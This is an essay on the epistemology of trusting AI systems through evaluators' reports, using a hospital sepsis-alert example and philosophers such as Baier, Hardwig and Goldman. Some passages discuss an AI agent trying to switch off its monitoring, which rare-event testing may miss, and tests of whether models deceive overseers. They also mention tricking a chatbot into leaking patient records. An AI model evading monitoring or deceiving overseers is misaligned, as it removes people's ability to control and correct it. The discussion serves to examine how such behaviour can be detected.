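# Trusting AI systems on the word of their evaluators

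## What does it mean to trust an AI system because one trusts its evaluators?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. The companies that build the systems (developers) test their own products. Auditing firms, non-profit research groups and government institutes test them too, and anyone who runs such tests and reports the results is an evaluator. Most people who depend on an AI system could not repeat the tests, so they rely on the evaluators' reports. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for a statement that others may believe on the speaker's word, and they disagree about when such belief is reasonable.

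A hospital might consider buying software that reads each patient's record and alerts nurses when the risk of sepsis looks high. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within days. Nobody on the staff can inspect the model inside the software. The hospital has only a report on how well the alerts picked out the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

Such reports can mislead badly. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating AI in healthcare, describes a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. When outsiders tested the model, its AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised performance. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

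A hospital can protect itself by testing a tool on its own patients' data. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. Among those using predictive models, about two thirds had checked most or all of their models for accuracy in this way, and 53% had done so for bias. A third had not checked most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitored them once in use. In an earlier survey cited in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did less of this checking than well-resourced ones, so they rely more on other people's tests.

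Users of health record software will soon have less information about its predictive tools to rely on. Since January 2025, American developers of certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, including who paid for it, how its makers validated it and how well it performs. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes them. In October 2026 the US health department finalized a rule that drops the requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Four months earlier, the health sector had asked the department for help evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

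The patient is even further from the evidence. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, point out that most members of the public are subject to AI rather than users of it. The patient did not choose the sepsis alert and may never learn that it exists.

### From the model to the reader

A person who trusts an AI system because they trust its evaluators depends on a test, an evaluator and a report, and something can go wrong at each step between the model and that person.

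Developers update their models, and an evaluator's report covers only the version the evaluator tested. A hospital that relies on the report may be running a later version, or the same version with different settings.

Trusting an evaluator also means trusting the evaluator's test. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), anyone who validates a model on data has to assume that the data accurately represent the real cases, that the cases will not change much over time, and that the score measures what the user cares about. A sepsis model could fail on the last point alone. If it mostly flags patients whom doctors have already begun to treat, it may score well but be of no use to a nurse.

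The evaluator may lack the skill to notice a problem, may notice it and keep quiet, or may never have seen the data that would have shown it. The report can then omit things. Developers sometimes have confidential material removed before publication (redaction), and a summary can reduce a page of caveats to a single word such as "safe". Finally, the reader can conclude more than the evaluation supports. An evaluator who found no serious problem has not shown that there is none, and a result from a city teaching hospital may not hold in a rural clinic.

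When a link is broken, the hospital can learn little about the model from the report but still feels informed. The model itself may not be bad. Strong links also don't make up for a weak one. For example, a report on last year's version is poor evidence about the current one, however good the evaluator is.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The hospital depends on a piece of software and on some people, but in different ways. The standard account of the difference comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on him without trusting him. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on that person's good will, so those who trust can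 be "betrayed, or at least let down".

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* observes that most later writers keep the idea of betrayal and drop that of being let down. Both are useful for thinking about evaluators. An evaluator who hides a dangerous finding betrays the readers, while one who does a sloppy job but believes in it only lets them down, though the patients may fare no better.

But it is awkward to ask for good will from an evaluator who will never meet the hospital's patients. Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about strangers and professionals. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, recounts Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor simply for being professional, and describes two accounts that try to improve on Baier's. For Katherine Hawley, to trust people is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. For Karen Jones,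 trustworthy people treat the fact that others are counting on them as a reason to come through. Both accounts fit evaluators. An evaluator who publishes a report makes a commitment that the work was done and the findings were reported, and a good evaluator takes more care because hospitals will act on the report.

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* puts it, is a property of the one who is trusted. Being trustworthy means deserving trust through competence, honesty and some care for those who rely on one. Trust often fails to match trustworthiness. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress that engineers can make a system safe and reliable but cannot program people's trust in it. People form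 their impressions from limited cues, which may not reflect how good the system is.

Many philosophers think no one can trust a model in Baier's sense, because software has no good will and makes no commitments. A review by Everett and colleagues quotes one who calls the idea "conceptual nonsense", but it also cites an experiment in which participants found it natural to say that they trust an AI, though not that they trust the moon. Nguyen also accepts that people can trust objects. Climbers, for example, trust a rope when they stop asking whether it will hold, and they feel something sharper than disappointment when it fails.

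Nguyen's account fits nurses who have stopped second-guessing the alerts well. But Nguyen does not suppose that a rope can be morally criticised, and the possibility of moral criticism is what matters to the hospital. When the model misses a dying patient, the people who built it and the people who vouched for it are the ones who can answer for the failure. In the stricter sense of "trust", the hospital relies on the model and trusts the evaluators.

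A hospital that uses an AI system because an auditor approved it might not even trust the auditor. In Baier's example, after someone has poisoned food in the shops, shoppers may keep buying because they count on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. The hospital can likewise count on the auditor's fear for its reputation. This is reliance rather than trust, and it works only as long as the auditor has more to fear from a false report than from an unwelcome one.

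### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Jacovi and colleagues use "trust" more loosely, so that it can apply to machines. On their definition, a person trusts a model to meet a "contract", meaning a stated expectation such as "catches most sepsis cases before the doctors do", and accepts the risk that it will not. They want the contract spelled out every time, since a model suited to one purpose can be useless for another.

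They then distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic grounds for such trust. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions and to find that this matches what the user already considers sound reasoning. A doctor earns intrinsic trust by supporting a diagnosis with respectable studies. Extrinsic trust rests on behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with demanding exams. For AI, extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the evaluation.

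Most people cannot establish intrinsic trust in an AI system, and simpler models would not change that. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which works through a series of questions that anyone can read. If the task requires expert knowledge, a layperson can read every question and still not know whether they are the right ones to ask.

Extrinsic trust requires that the model and the evaluation each be trustworthy, and these two requirements are independent. Ideally, a model can pass a trustworthy evaluation only if it is capable of keeping the contract. The evidence may come from test sets, from the model's record in real use, or "by proxy" from an expert's opinion, as in the hospital's case. The paper notes in passing that the expert may have nothing at stake in the model's decisions. It also notes that what makes an expert trustworthy is a question about trust between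 people, which its theory of trust in machines does not cover.

Either requirement can fail without the other. A sound evaluation of a bad model would normally produce an adverse report, so a hospital holding a favourable one is usually in one of three positions. If the model is good and the evaluation is sound, the purchase turns out well. If the model is good but the evaluation is worthless, the purchase still turns out well, but only by luck. If the model is bad and the evaluation is worthless, patients suffer, partly because the hospital relied on the report. The hospital cannot tell which of these positions it is in.

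Trust based on an evaluator's report is warranted only if the report would have been different had the model been different. Jacovi and colleagues use the same idea to define warranted trust, which they say is trust caused by the model's trustworthiness. In principle, one can test for this by measuring how far people trust the model, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If their trust does not change, it came from something else. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a handsome user interface, which may accompany a good model because a rich developer can afford both, but which would look just as handsome on a bad one. A famous evaluator's name can work in the same way. If the evaluator would have passed a much worse model, its name carries no information about this one, even if it earned its reputation on other work.

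An evaluator's credibility is evidence about a model, but it cannot make a bad model good. A sepsis alert that misses one case in three will still miss one in three after a respected institute approves it. Evaluators sometimes help improve models, because developers fix the problems evaluators find. But the improvement comes from the fix, and someone has to test the fixed version.

Researchers disagree about how much of the underlying evidence the public should see. Knowles and Richards argue that people do not need to trust individual AI systems. They need "the sanction of authority", an assurance from expert auditors with the power to enforce their decisions. Knowles and Richards think explaining a model's inner workings to the public could even do harm, by suggesting that everyone has to judge for themselves. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*,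 ask for more. They argue that a trustworthy system for helping decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or burden is competent, responds to the morally relevant facts, and comes with public evidence of both. Knowles and Richards also want some disclosure, with auditors explaining what they look for and the industry admitting in public when it withdraws a harmful system. But a citizen who has only the auditors' assurance, and no evidence for it, cannot tell a sound evaluation from a worthless one.

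### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs competence, honesty and access. Competence means knowing which tests would expose a bad model. It is specific to the job, so experts in software security may know nothing about sepsis. Honesty means reporting what the tests showed, including what they could not settle. Access means being able to examine enough of the system, for long enough, to run the tests that matter. Anyone who can send a model inputs and read its outputs can answer some questions, but many rigorous audits need more access than that.

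An evaluator is independent if it has no ties of money, access, career or friendship that would give it reason to favour the developer. Independence matters because it protects honesty, but it does not make an evaluator competent, and an evaluator with close ties may still report the truth. Readers can often find out about such ties, whereas they cannot directly observe whether an evaluator is honest.

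Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use "independent" more broadly. An independent evaluator can exercise its own judgment and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It must also be able to run and repeat the tests and keep operating over time. The developer usually decides who gets access and in what form, so an evaluator may have to ask the company it is judging for part of what it needs to be independent.

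### Who the evaluators are

Developers' internal teams usually have the best access and often the most skill, but they work for the company whose product they judge. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed third-party auditing to address this problem. An outside auditor would get privileged and secure access to private information and check whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate.

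In other industries, such outsiders may be public officials, as with nursing home inspections, or private parties, as with the testing of children's toys. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a comparison of audit systems, that choice typically determines whether the audited company pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors of the leading AI companies because they can offer higher salaries than government agencies, bring specialised skills and grow faster. It also cites a poll in which Americans preferred independent experts to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. The poll doesn't show whether such experts deserve that trust. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) says that audits can add to trust only if people trust the auditors and if failing an audit has real consequences.

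Non-profit groups do much of the best-known outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It relies mainly on donations and refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it access to models and large amounts of free use. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave, also began as non-profits. Some outside evaluators now work temporarily inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff.

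Governments have set up their own evaluation institutes, which can pool their work. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of three joint tests by an international network of ten such institutes. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and its staff are among the report's authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis, and no record shows Kenya running a model. Fewer institutes ran the models than are named on the cover, so a reader might wrongly count each named institute as a separate witness to the results.

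## When is it reasonable to believe an evaluator whose work one cannot check?

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) gave examples of the many things he believed without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence means having to take the word of people who hold evidence one cannot check. A hospital that reads an evaluator's report on a sepsis model is in the same position.

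### Hardwig's case for deferring to experts

Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Applied to the hospital, the argument runs like this:

1. The evaluator has evidence that the model works, having run the tests and analysed the results.
2. The hospital does not have that evidence. It may also lack the skill to gather it, to judge how good it is, or even to understand it.
3. The hospital has good reason to think that the evaluator did the work needed to get such evidence.
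4. So the hospital has good reason to believe that the model works.

Someone could accept the first three steps but reject the fourth because they think a rational person needs evidence of their own. Hardwig replies that a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would then be irrational. People would also become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them would hold a smaller part of the evidence. His reply shows that some deference must be rational, but not that it is rational to defer to any particular evaluator.

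Hardwig thinks the hospital's reason for trusting the model is odd, because it is evidence about the evaluator and not about the model. On this view, the case for the model gets no stronger when the hospital hears about the tests, or when ten hospitals recommend the model to one another because of one report. Someone has to hold the evidence itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this "no-evidence thesis", and a careful evaluator's report surely is evidence, in the ordinary sense, that a model works. But whether or not we call the report evidence, the hospital's reason still depends on the evaluator's.

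Hardwig argues that deferring is often more rational than making up one's own mind. Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error. Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal, since anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A hospital manager who reads a few articles on machine learning and then overrules the evaluator has probably replaced a better judgment with a worse one. The manager can raise objections, but only someone with the evaluator's training can tell whether they are good. It may be wise to ask a statistician about the report, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed ways for laypeople to compare experts, but the hospital then depends on the statistician too.

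Hardwig defines experts as people who have studied a question systematically and at length, so sounding like an expert is not enough to justify deference. Experts can still be wrong, and he expects them to do better than laypeople only where such study is an effective way of settling the question. Where the best experts disagree, he advises laypeople to suspend judgment. Those who have to act anyway should admit that they are choosing on some other basis.

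Laypeople may also refuse to defer to an expert because they suspect the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks it is often fair for a layperson to attack the person instead of the argument, though doing so is usually a fallacy. Bias matters less to other experts, who can test a colleague's arguments. The evaluator's motives are among the few things the hospital can weigh, because it cannot test the arguments itself.

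Hardwig later argued, in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), that a layperson's grounds for believing an expert include the expert's character. As *Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises it, the layperson has to judge whether the expert is truthful, competent, conscientious and realistic about the limits of their knowledge. The last is easy to overlook, since an honest and skilled evaluator may not notice where their expertise ends.

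Experts also take one another's work on trust. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. Large AI evaluations are team efforts too, and the person who signs the report may have taken much of it on trust.

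### Must the reader have reasons to believe the evaluator?

Hardwig's third step was that the hospital has good reason to think the evaluator did the work, which leaves open how much reason it needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* raises the general question of whether hearers need any grounds for thinking a speaker reliable.

David Hume thought that people need grounds for believing what others tell them. In his essay on miracles (1748), he argued that people believe witnesses because experience has shown them that testimony usually matches the facts. Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought that belief comes first. Children believe what adults tell them before they have any idea whether adults are honest, and they learn to doubt only when somebody deceives them. C. A. J. Coady, who took Reid's side in 1992, added that Hume's argument is circular, because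 nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of other people's statements against the facts, and people know about everyone else's experience only through testimony. On Reid and Coady's view, a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some reason for doubt.

Elizabeth Fricker (1994) rejects a premise often used to support the default view, which is that hearers generally cannot get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy. If that were true, people could regularly learn from others only if they were entitled to believe them without confirmation. Fricker argues that a hearer needs to establish only that this speaker is probably sincere and competent on this subject, not that people in general tell the truth. A hearer can look for signs of both sincerity and competence.

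Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position, requiring both that the speaker's statement be reliable and that the hearer have at least some positive reason to accept it. In one of her examples, someone finds what looks like an alien's diary, written in what looks like English. Even if every entry is true, the finder is not justified in believing the diary, because they have no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries.

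Suppose a hospital learns that the developer paid for the evaluator's report. Hume considered a witness's interest in the matter a reason for suspicion, and defenders of the default view can agree, because their default holds only while there is no reason for doubt. The hospital therefore needs other support, such as similar results from an evaluator without ties to the developer. Fricker would have wanted such support from the start, so the two sides ask for much the same thing once a reader knows about a serious conflict of interest.

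If trust is the default, a hospital that doesn't know about an evaluator's ties may be justified in believing the report, even if it never asked who paid for it. Fricker's view is stricter: the hospital should have been alert to signs of trouble, and payment is an obvious thing to ask about. Her standard seems right for a hospital that is spending money on software and has months to decide, but it would be harsh on a patient, who may not know that a report exists.

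Lackey's position implies that diligence by the reader is not enough. A hospital can ask all the right questions and get honest answers, but if the tests were poor, it still has no good basis for its belief.

A conflict of interest weakens one reason for believing a report, which is that the evaluator had no motive to shade the findings. It also matters which findings the evaluator had a motive to report. If a developer pays an evaluator who still issues an adverse report, the payment is no reason to doubt the adverse findings.

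### When nobody understands the system

Someone held each piece of the evidence in the physics experiment, although nobody held all of it. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists who use AI can no longer count on someone holding each piece.

Koskinen starts from a view widely accepted among philosophers who study scientific collaboration. Scientists cannot recheck everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust one another in the moral sense, as people who could betray them and who can answer for their work. Peer review and good record-keeping reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, since reviewers have to be honest too. The view extends easily to instruments, since an astronomer who doesn't understand the telescope trusts the people who built it, as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

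Koskinen applies the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of "essential epistemic opacity" to AI models. A process is essentially opaque to people if, given their nature, they could never know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. Someone who doesn't understand a telescope can learn how it works, but Koskinen thinks no human being, including the developers, could learn to follow everything that happens inside many of today's models. Instruments also have value judgments built into them, such as how many false alarms to accept for each case they catch. Scientists normally trust a colleague to make such choices acceptably. Koskinen argues that nobody can take full and informed responsibility for these choices in an opaque model, so scientists who rely on it do so blindly.

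One of her examples is a small, brightly coloured patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When someone photographed a scene containing the patch, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. It was not entirely clear why this worked. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but could easily miss an equally serious error that looked more plausible.

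Durán and Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2019) that scientists may believe the results of an opaque computer simulation, without examining its inner workings, if they can show that it consistently produces reliable ones. They can show this by checking the simulation against known results, testing whether its results hold up under different assumptions, looking at how similar simulations have fared, and drawing on expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes what many scientists do, but objects that it accounts only for reliance and leaves out trust between responsible people, which she thinks science needs.

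Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that people can rely on an opaque system without trusting someone who understands it. The example is AlphaFold2, an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody fully understands how it does this, but biologists have good evidence that it works. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. Assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which team made which. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2's predictions were often practically indistinguishable from the experimental structures. According to Ortmann, relying on an opaque system requires compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where people use it,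 and "trustable researchers" who have tested it properly.

Ortmann's account still requires trust, since a biologist who has never taken part in CASP has to trust the people who run it. Koskinen wants someone who can vouch for how the model works, whereas Ortmann is content with someone who can vouch for how it was tested. An evaluator can do the second without the first. If Ortmann is right, Hardwig's argument applies to opaque AI almost unchanged, because the person at the end of the chain of trust has evidence about the model's behaviour.

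AlphaFold2 seems to show that he is right about some systems. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, but points out that its predictions are not empirically tested. Biologists trust its predictions for proteins that nobody has examined in the laboratory because of its record on others. *The epistemic cost of opacity* argues that a doctor who relies on a reliable but opaque AI system is merely lucky when it is right, and so does not know that the diagnosis is correct. The doctor may indeed lack knowledge, but still has to choose a treatment, and a good record is a sensible basis for that choice. The objection is stronger for the individual patient, because a model that is right 95 times in 100 gives the doctor no way to tell which five patients it got wrong.

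*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) argues that the grounds for relying on deep learning are philosophically new and cannot be reduced to trust in instruments or in experts.

### Who can answer for an opaque system?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes a different part of Koskinen's case, the idea that people can take full responsibility only for what they fully understand. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old causes, even though they often have no idea why the child acts as it does and the child's brain is more complicated than any existing AI. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so by Koskinen's standard they could not take full responsibility for their own conclusions.

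Peters proposes a weaker standard, under which developers can take responsibility for a model if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Independent auditing bodies can then check that they have done so. Peters also warns that the stronger standard could do harm, because a company could excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its product.

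Mark Ryan (2020) has the same worry in *In AI We Trust*, and concludes from it that only people and their organisations can be trusted. He criticises a European Commission expert group that in 2019 asked for AI technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people behind it. Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On the "rational" account, trusting people means predicting that they will do something. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan, like Baier, counts this as mere reliance. The other two accounts require good will or an ability to answer for one's actions, and Ryan argues that AI has neither.

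Ryan quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who says that blaming an artefact for what we designed it to do is a way of disowning responsibility for the design. Some philosophers think it unfair to hold developers responsible for systems that learn and act in ways nobody planned. Ryan finds it absurd that a car maker could deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He and Koskinen agree that AI cannot be trusted in the moral sense, but she thinks nobody can fill the gap this leaves, while he thinks companies should be required to fill it.

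*Beyond the algorithm* describes an account of trustworthiness by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp that challenges Ryan and Bryson. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and hold that good will can strengthen it but is not necessary. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. A sepsis alert, for example, ought to flag sepsis. If it consistently flags only patients whom doctors are already treating, it may be reliable in a sense, but it fails to meet that obligation. This is a strong objection because it preserves the difference between trustworthiness and mere reliability, which Ryan thought was lost without good will or blame.

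It helps the hospital less than it might seem to. Designers' intentions may not match patients' needs. An alert designed mainly to increase billing could fulfil that function perfectly without serving patients. When a system fails in its obligations, patients still need a person or a company to hold to account. The hospital also still depends on evaluators to find out whether the model has the right disposition.

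Ryan restricted his argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, but many current systems are much more general. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take Hardwig's point that nobody can master every subject, and extend it to AI agents that look for and produce knowledge with little human input. They think trust in such agents can rest on demonstrated competence, good intellectual conduct, and whether others can show the agents' claims to be wrong. They all work at Google, which develops such agents, but they want these three properties to be verifiable, and someone still has to check them.

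### A safety claim with no answer to check against

AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable case for Ortmann, because laboratories can work out a protein's true structure and compare it with the prediction. It is harder to check the claim that an AI agent will never try to switch off the software that monitors it.

The feared failure, such as an agent trying to switch off its monitoring, might be very rare. Suppose an evaluator gives the agent 3,000 tasks and it behaves well on all of them. An agent that tried to switch off its monitoring on one task in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). If customers gave that agent a million tasks a day, it would try about a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones, and evaluators often cannot be sure of that.

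For some safety claims, there is no answer to check against. A hospital eventually learns which of its patients had sepsis, but an evaluator who wants to know what an agent would do in a situation that has never arisen can only build an imitation of it. If the agent behaves well, that may be only because the imitation was unconvincing. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) finds that scientists make generative AI reliable enough for research by using established knowledge of their subject to filter out bad results. Without comparable knowledge, it may be impossible to use the model reliably.

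Ortmann's own standard implies that nobody should rely on the claim that the agent will never switch off its monitoring, because no one has compellingly established it by testing. Koskinen's worry looked excessive for protein structures, but it is more serious here. An engineer can vouch for a bridge under a load it has never carried because the engineer understands how steel behaves. Evaluators of an opaque model have much less understanding to make up for the tests they can't run.

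Peters's point about responsibility still holds. A developer who promises to watch the agent, shut it down if necessary and pay for any damage has a reason to be careful, and that may be enough to make some uses acceptable. But nobody can tell from the promise whether the failure will happen.

Hardwig's argument works only for questions that long, systematic inquiry is an effective way to settle, and only if the chain of people taking one another's word ends with someone who has the evidence. If nobody has good evidence that the agent is safe, there is no expert on that question to defer to, however impressive the evaluators are.

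Evaluators can still vouch for narrower claims, such as that they tested the agent on a particular set of 3,000 tasks, with a specified level of access and for a specified time, and that it never tried to switch off its monitoring. They have the evidence for these claims, so a reader has good reason to believe them if they are honest and competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes plain assertions from "guarded" ones such as "I am pretty sure that". A reader who shortens "we found no sign of a problem" to "the agent is safe" drops a similar qualification and believes something the evaluator never vouched for.

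Evaluators may add that they think the agent is safe. They have usually thought about such failures for longer than their readers, so their opinion deserves some weight. But two honest evaluators could look at the same 3,000 results and reasonably disagree about whether the agent is safe.

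## How can a layperson tell which evaluators to believe?

Suppose two evaluators test the same sepsis alert, and one recommends it while the other warns against it. The hospital has to decide which of them to believe. Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees. Even if the hospital cannot follow the evaluators' reasoning, it can have grounds for thinking that one of them knows better than the other. Goldman suggests looking at five things:

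1. the arguments the experts give
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including any formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

### Arguments and agreement

Much of what an evaluator says in defence of a report is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning only experts can tell whether it is true. But the hospital can still see whether evaluators answer each other's objections. If one evaluator objects that doctors had already begun treating most of the patients the alert flagged, and the other never answers, the hospital has some reason to side with the critic. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too.

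Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that this helps in a serious dispute. Skilled debaters can answer almost any objection, and a layperson can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. A hospital will probably learn more from questions whose answers it can understand, such as which version the evaluator tested, on how many patients, and with what access. The hospital has reason to doubt an evaluator who won't say. Most competent evaluators can answer, so these questions weed out bad evaluators but don't identify the best.

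Agreement among experts can be strong evidence, but only if they did not simply copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, however reliable the guru is. He argues that a second expert's agreement counts only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's condition does not hold in general. Even so, the hospital has good reason to ask how the experts came to agree.

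Goldman says a second expert can add to the evidence by running a separate experiment, or by looking hard for flaws in the first expert's reasoning and finding none that matter. AI evaluators who share a faulty set of test questions have done neither. A reader should also check who did the testing, since the report on the 2025 joint test of AI agents named some institutes that had not run the models.

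Levy objects that outsiders can't judge whether experts are independent enough, because good scientists rely on one another all the time and only insiders know how much is too much. This is a serious problem for someone judging a whole science, but it matters less for a single evaluation, where the report can state who ran which tests on which data. Even then, the hospital would still miss a mistaken assumption that every evaluator shares.

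When evaluators disagree, they may be answering different questions. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. A British advisory committee recommended against them because their safety was uncertain, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. Watson, like Hardwig, thinks laypeople should suspend judgment when experts conflict on the same factual question, as these two bodies did. A few days later the British government authorised the vaccines anyway. It could do so without disputing the committee's medical view because it was also weighing other harms, such as disrupted schooling.

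Two AI evaluators can agree that a hospital's sepsis alert misses one case in three but disagree about whether that is acceptable. The hospital should defer to them on the miss rate, but whether to accept it is partly the hospital's own decision, because it knows how well its nurses would catch the missed patients without the alert.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university that grants a degree is vouching that the graduate has mastered the methods its own experts use. Credentials help rule out people with no relevant training, but they seldom settle a dispute between qualified people. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of those casting doubt on climate science.

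Credentials are even less useful in AI evaluation, because the field has had little time to develop its own. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from the American non-profit Fathom, describes independent AI evaluation as growing but still young. Many evaluators therefore have credentials from neighbouring fields, but a doctorate in machine learning, for example, doesn't show that someone can test a model on hospital patients.

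Outsiders can more easily discover conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Given this gap, a reader should expect good news from company-sponsored studies and be less impressed by it. The gap doesn't prove that those studies were wrong, since companies may have chosen to fund research on their most promising drugs.

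A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Goldman suggests that researchers may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders because their funding depends on it. In AI, an evaluator who hopes to keep working with developers has a reason to understate problems, while one whose donors worry about catastrophe has a reason to exaggerate them. Levy points out that in long disputes each side accuses the other of bias, and that laypeople can't easily tell whose incentives distort their judgment more. Evidence about interests is therefore most useful to the hospital when only one of the two evaluators has an obvious tie to the developer.

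### What a usable track record would look like

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can't judge some claims when an expert makes them but can easily check them later. Few people could work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, especially if there were so many possible answers that a correct guess was unlikely.

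An AI evaluator could build a record in the same way. Before each of 20 hospitals starts using a sepsis alert, the evaluator could publish a forecast of what share of cases the alert will catch there and how many false alarms the nurses will get each day. A year later, the hospitals could publish the real figures. Anyone could then compare the forecasts with the results, provided the evaluator had announced every forecast in advance and could not drop the bad ones.

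Some adverse findings are even easier to check. If an evaluator reports that an attacker can trick a hospital's chatbot into revealing patients' records, other people can try the same trick. Clean reports take longer to check, because there may be problems that nobody has looked for. But they can still be shown to be wrong. Anyone who had vouched for the advertised accuracy of Epic's sepsis model would have lost credibility when outsiders tested it and found it less accurate.

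Evaluators who warn about rare disasters seldom build a track record. Suppose one evaluator thinks an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and another puts the chance at 0.01%. The chance of ten years passing without a disaster is about 90% if the first evaluator is right (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90) and about 99.9% if the second is. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely help a layperson choose between them, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

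More cases would help show who is right. Across 300 similar systems, each running for a year, the pessimist would expect about three disasters and the optimist would expect none. But nobody wants to settle the question by waiting for disasters, and there may never be 300 similar systems.

A successful warning is also hard to verify afterward. If the developer listens and fixes the problem, no disaster follows, and the evaluator may look like an alarmist. Levy describes the same difficulty with car mechanics, where a driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Meanwhile, an evaluator who calls every system safe can look right for years before a disaster happens.

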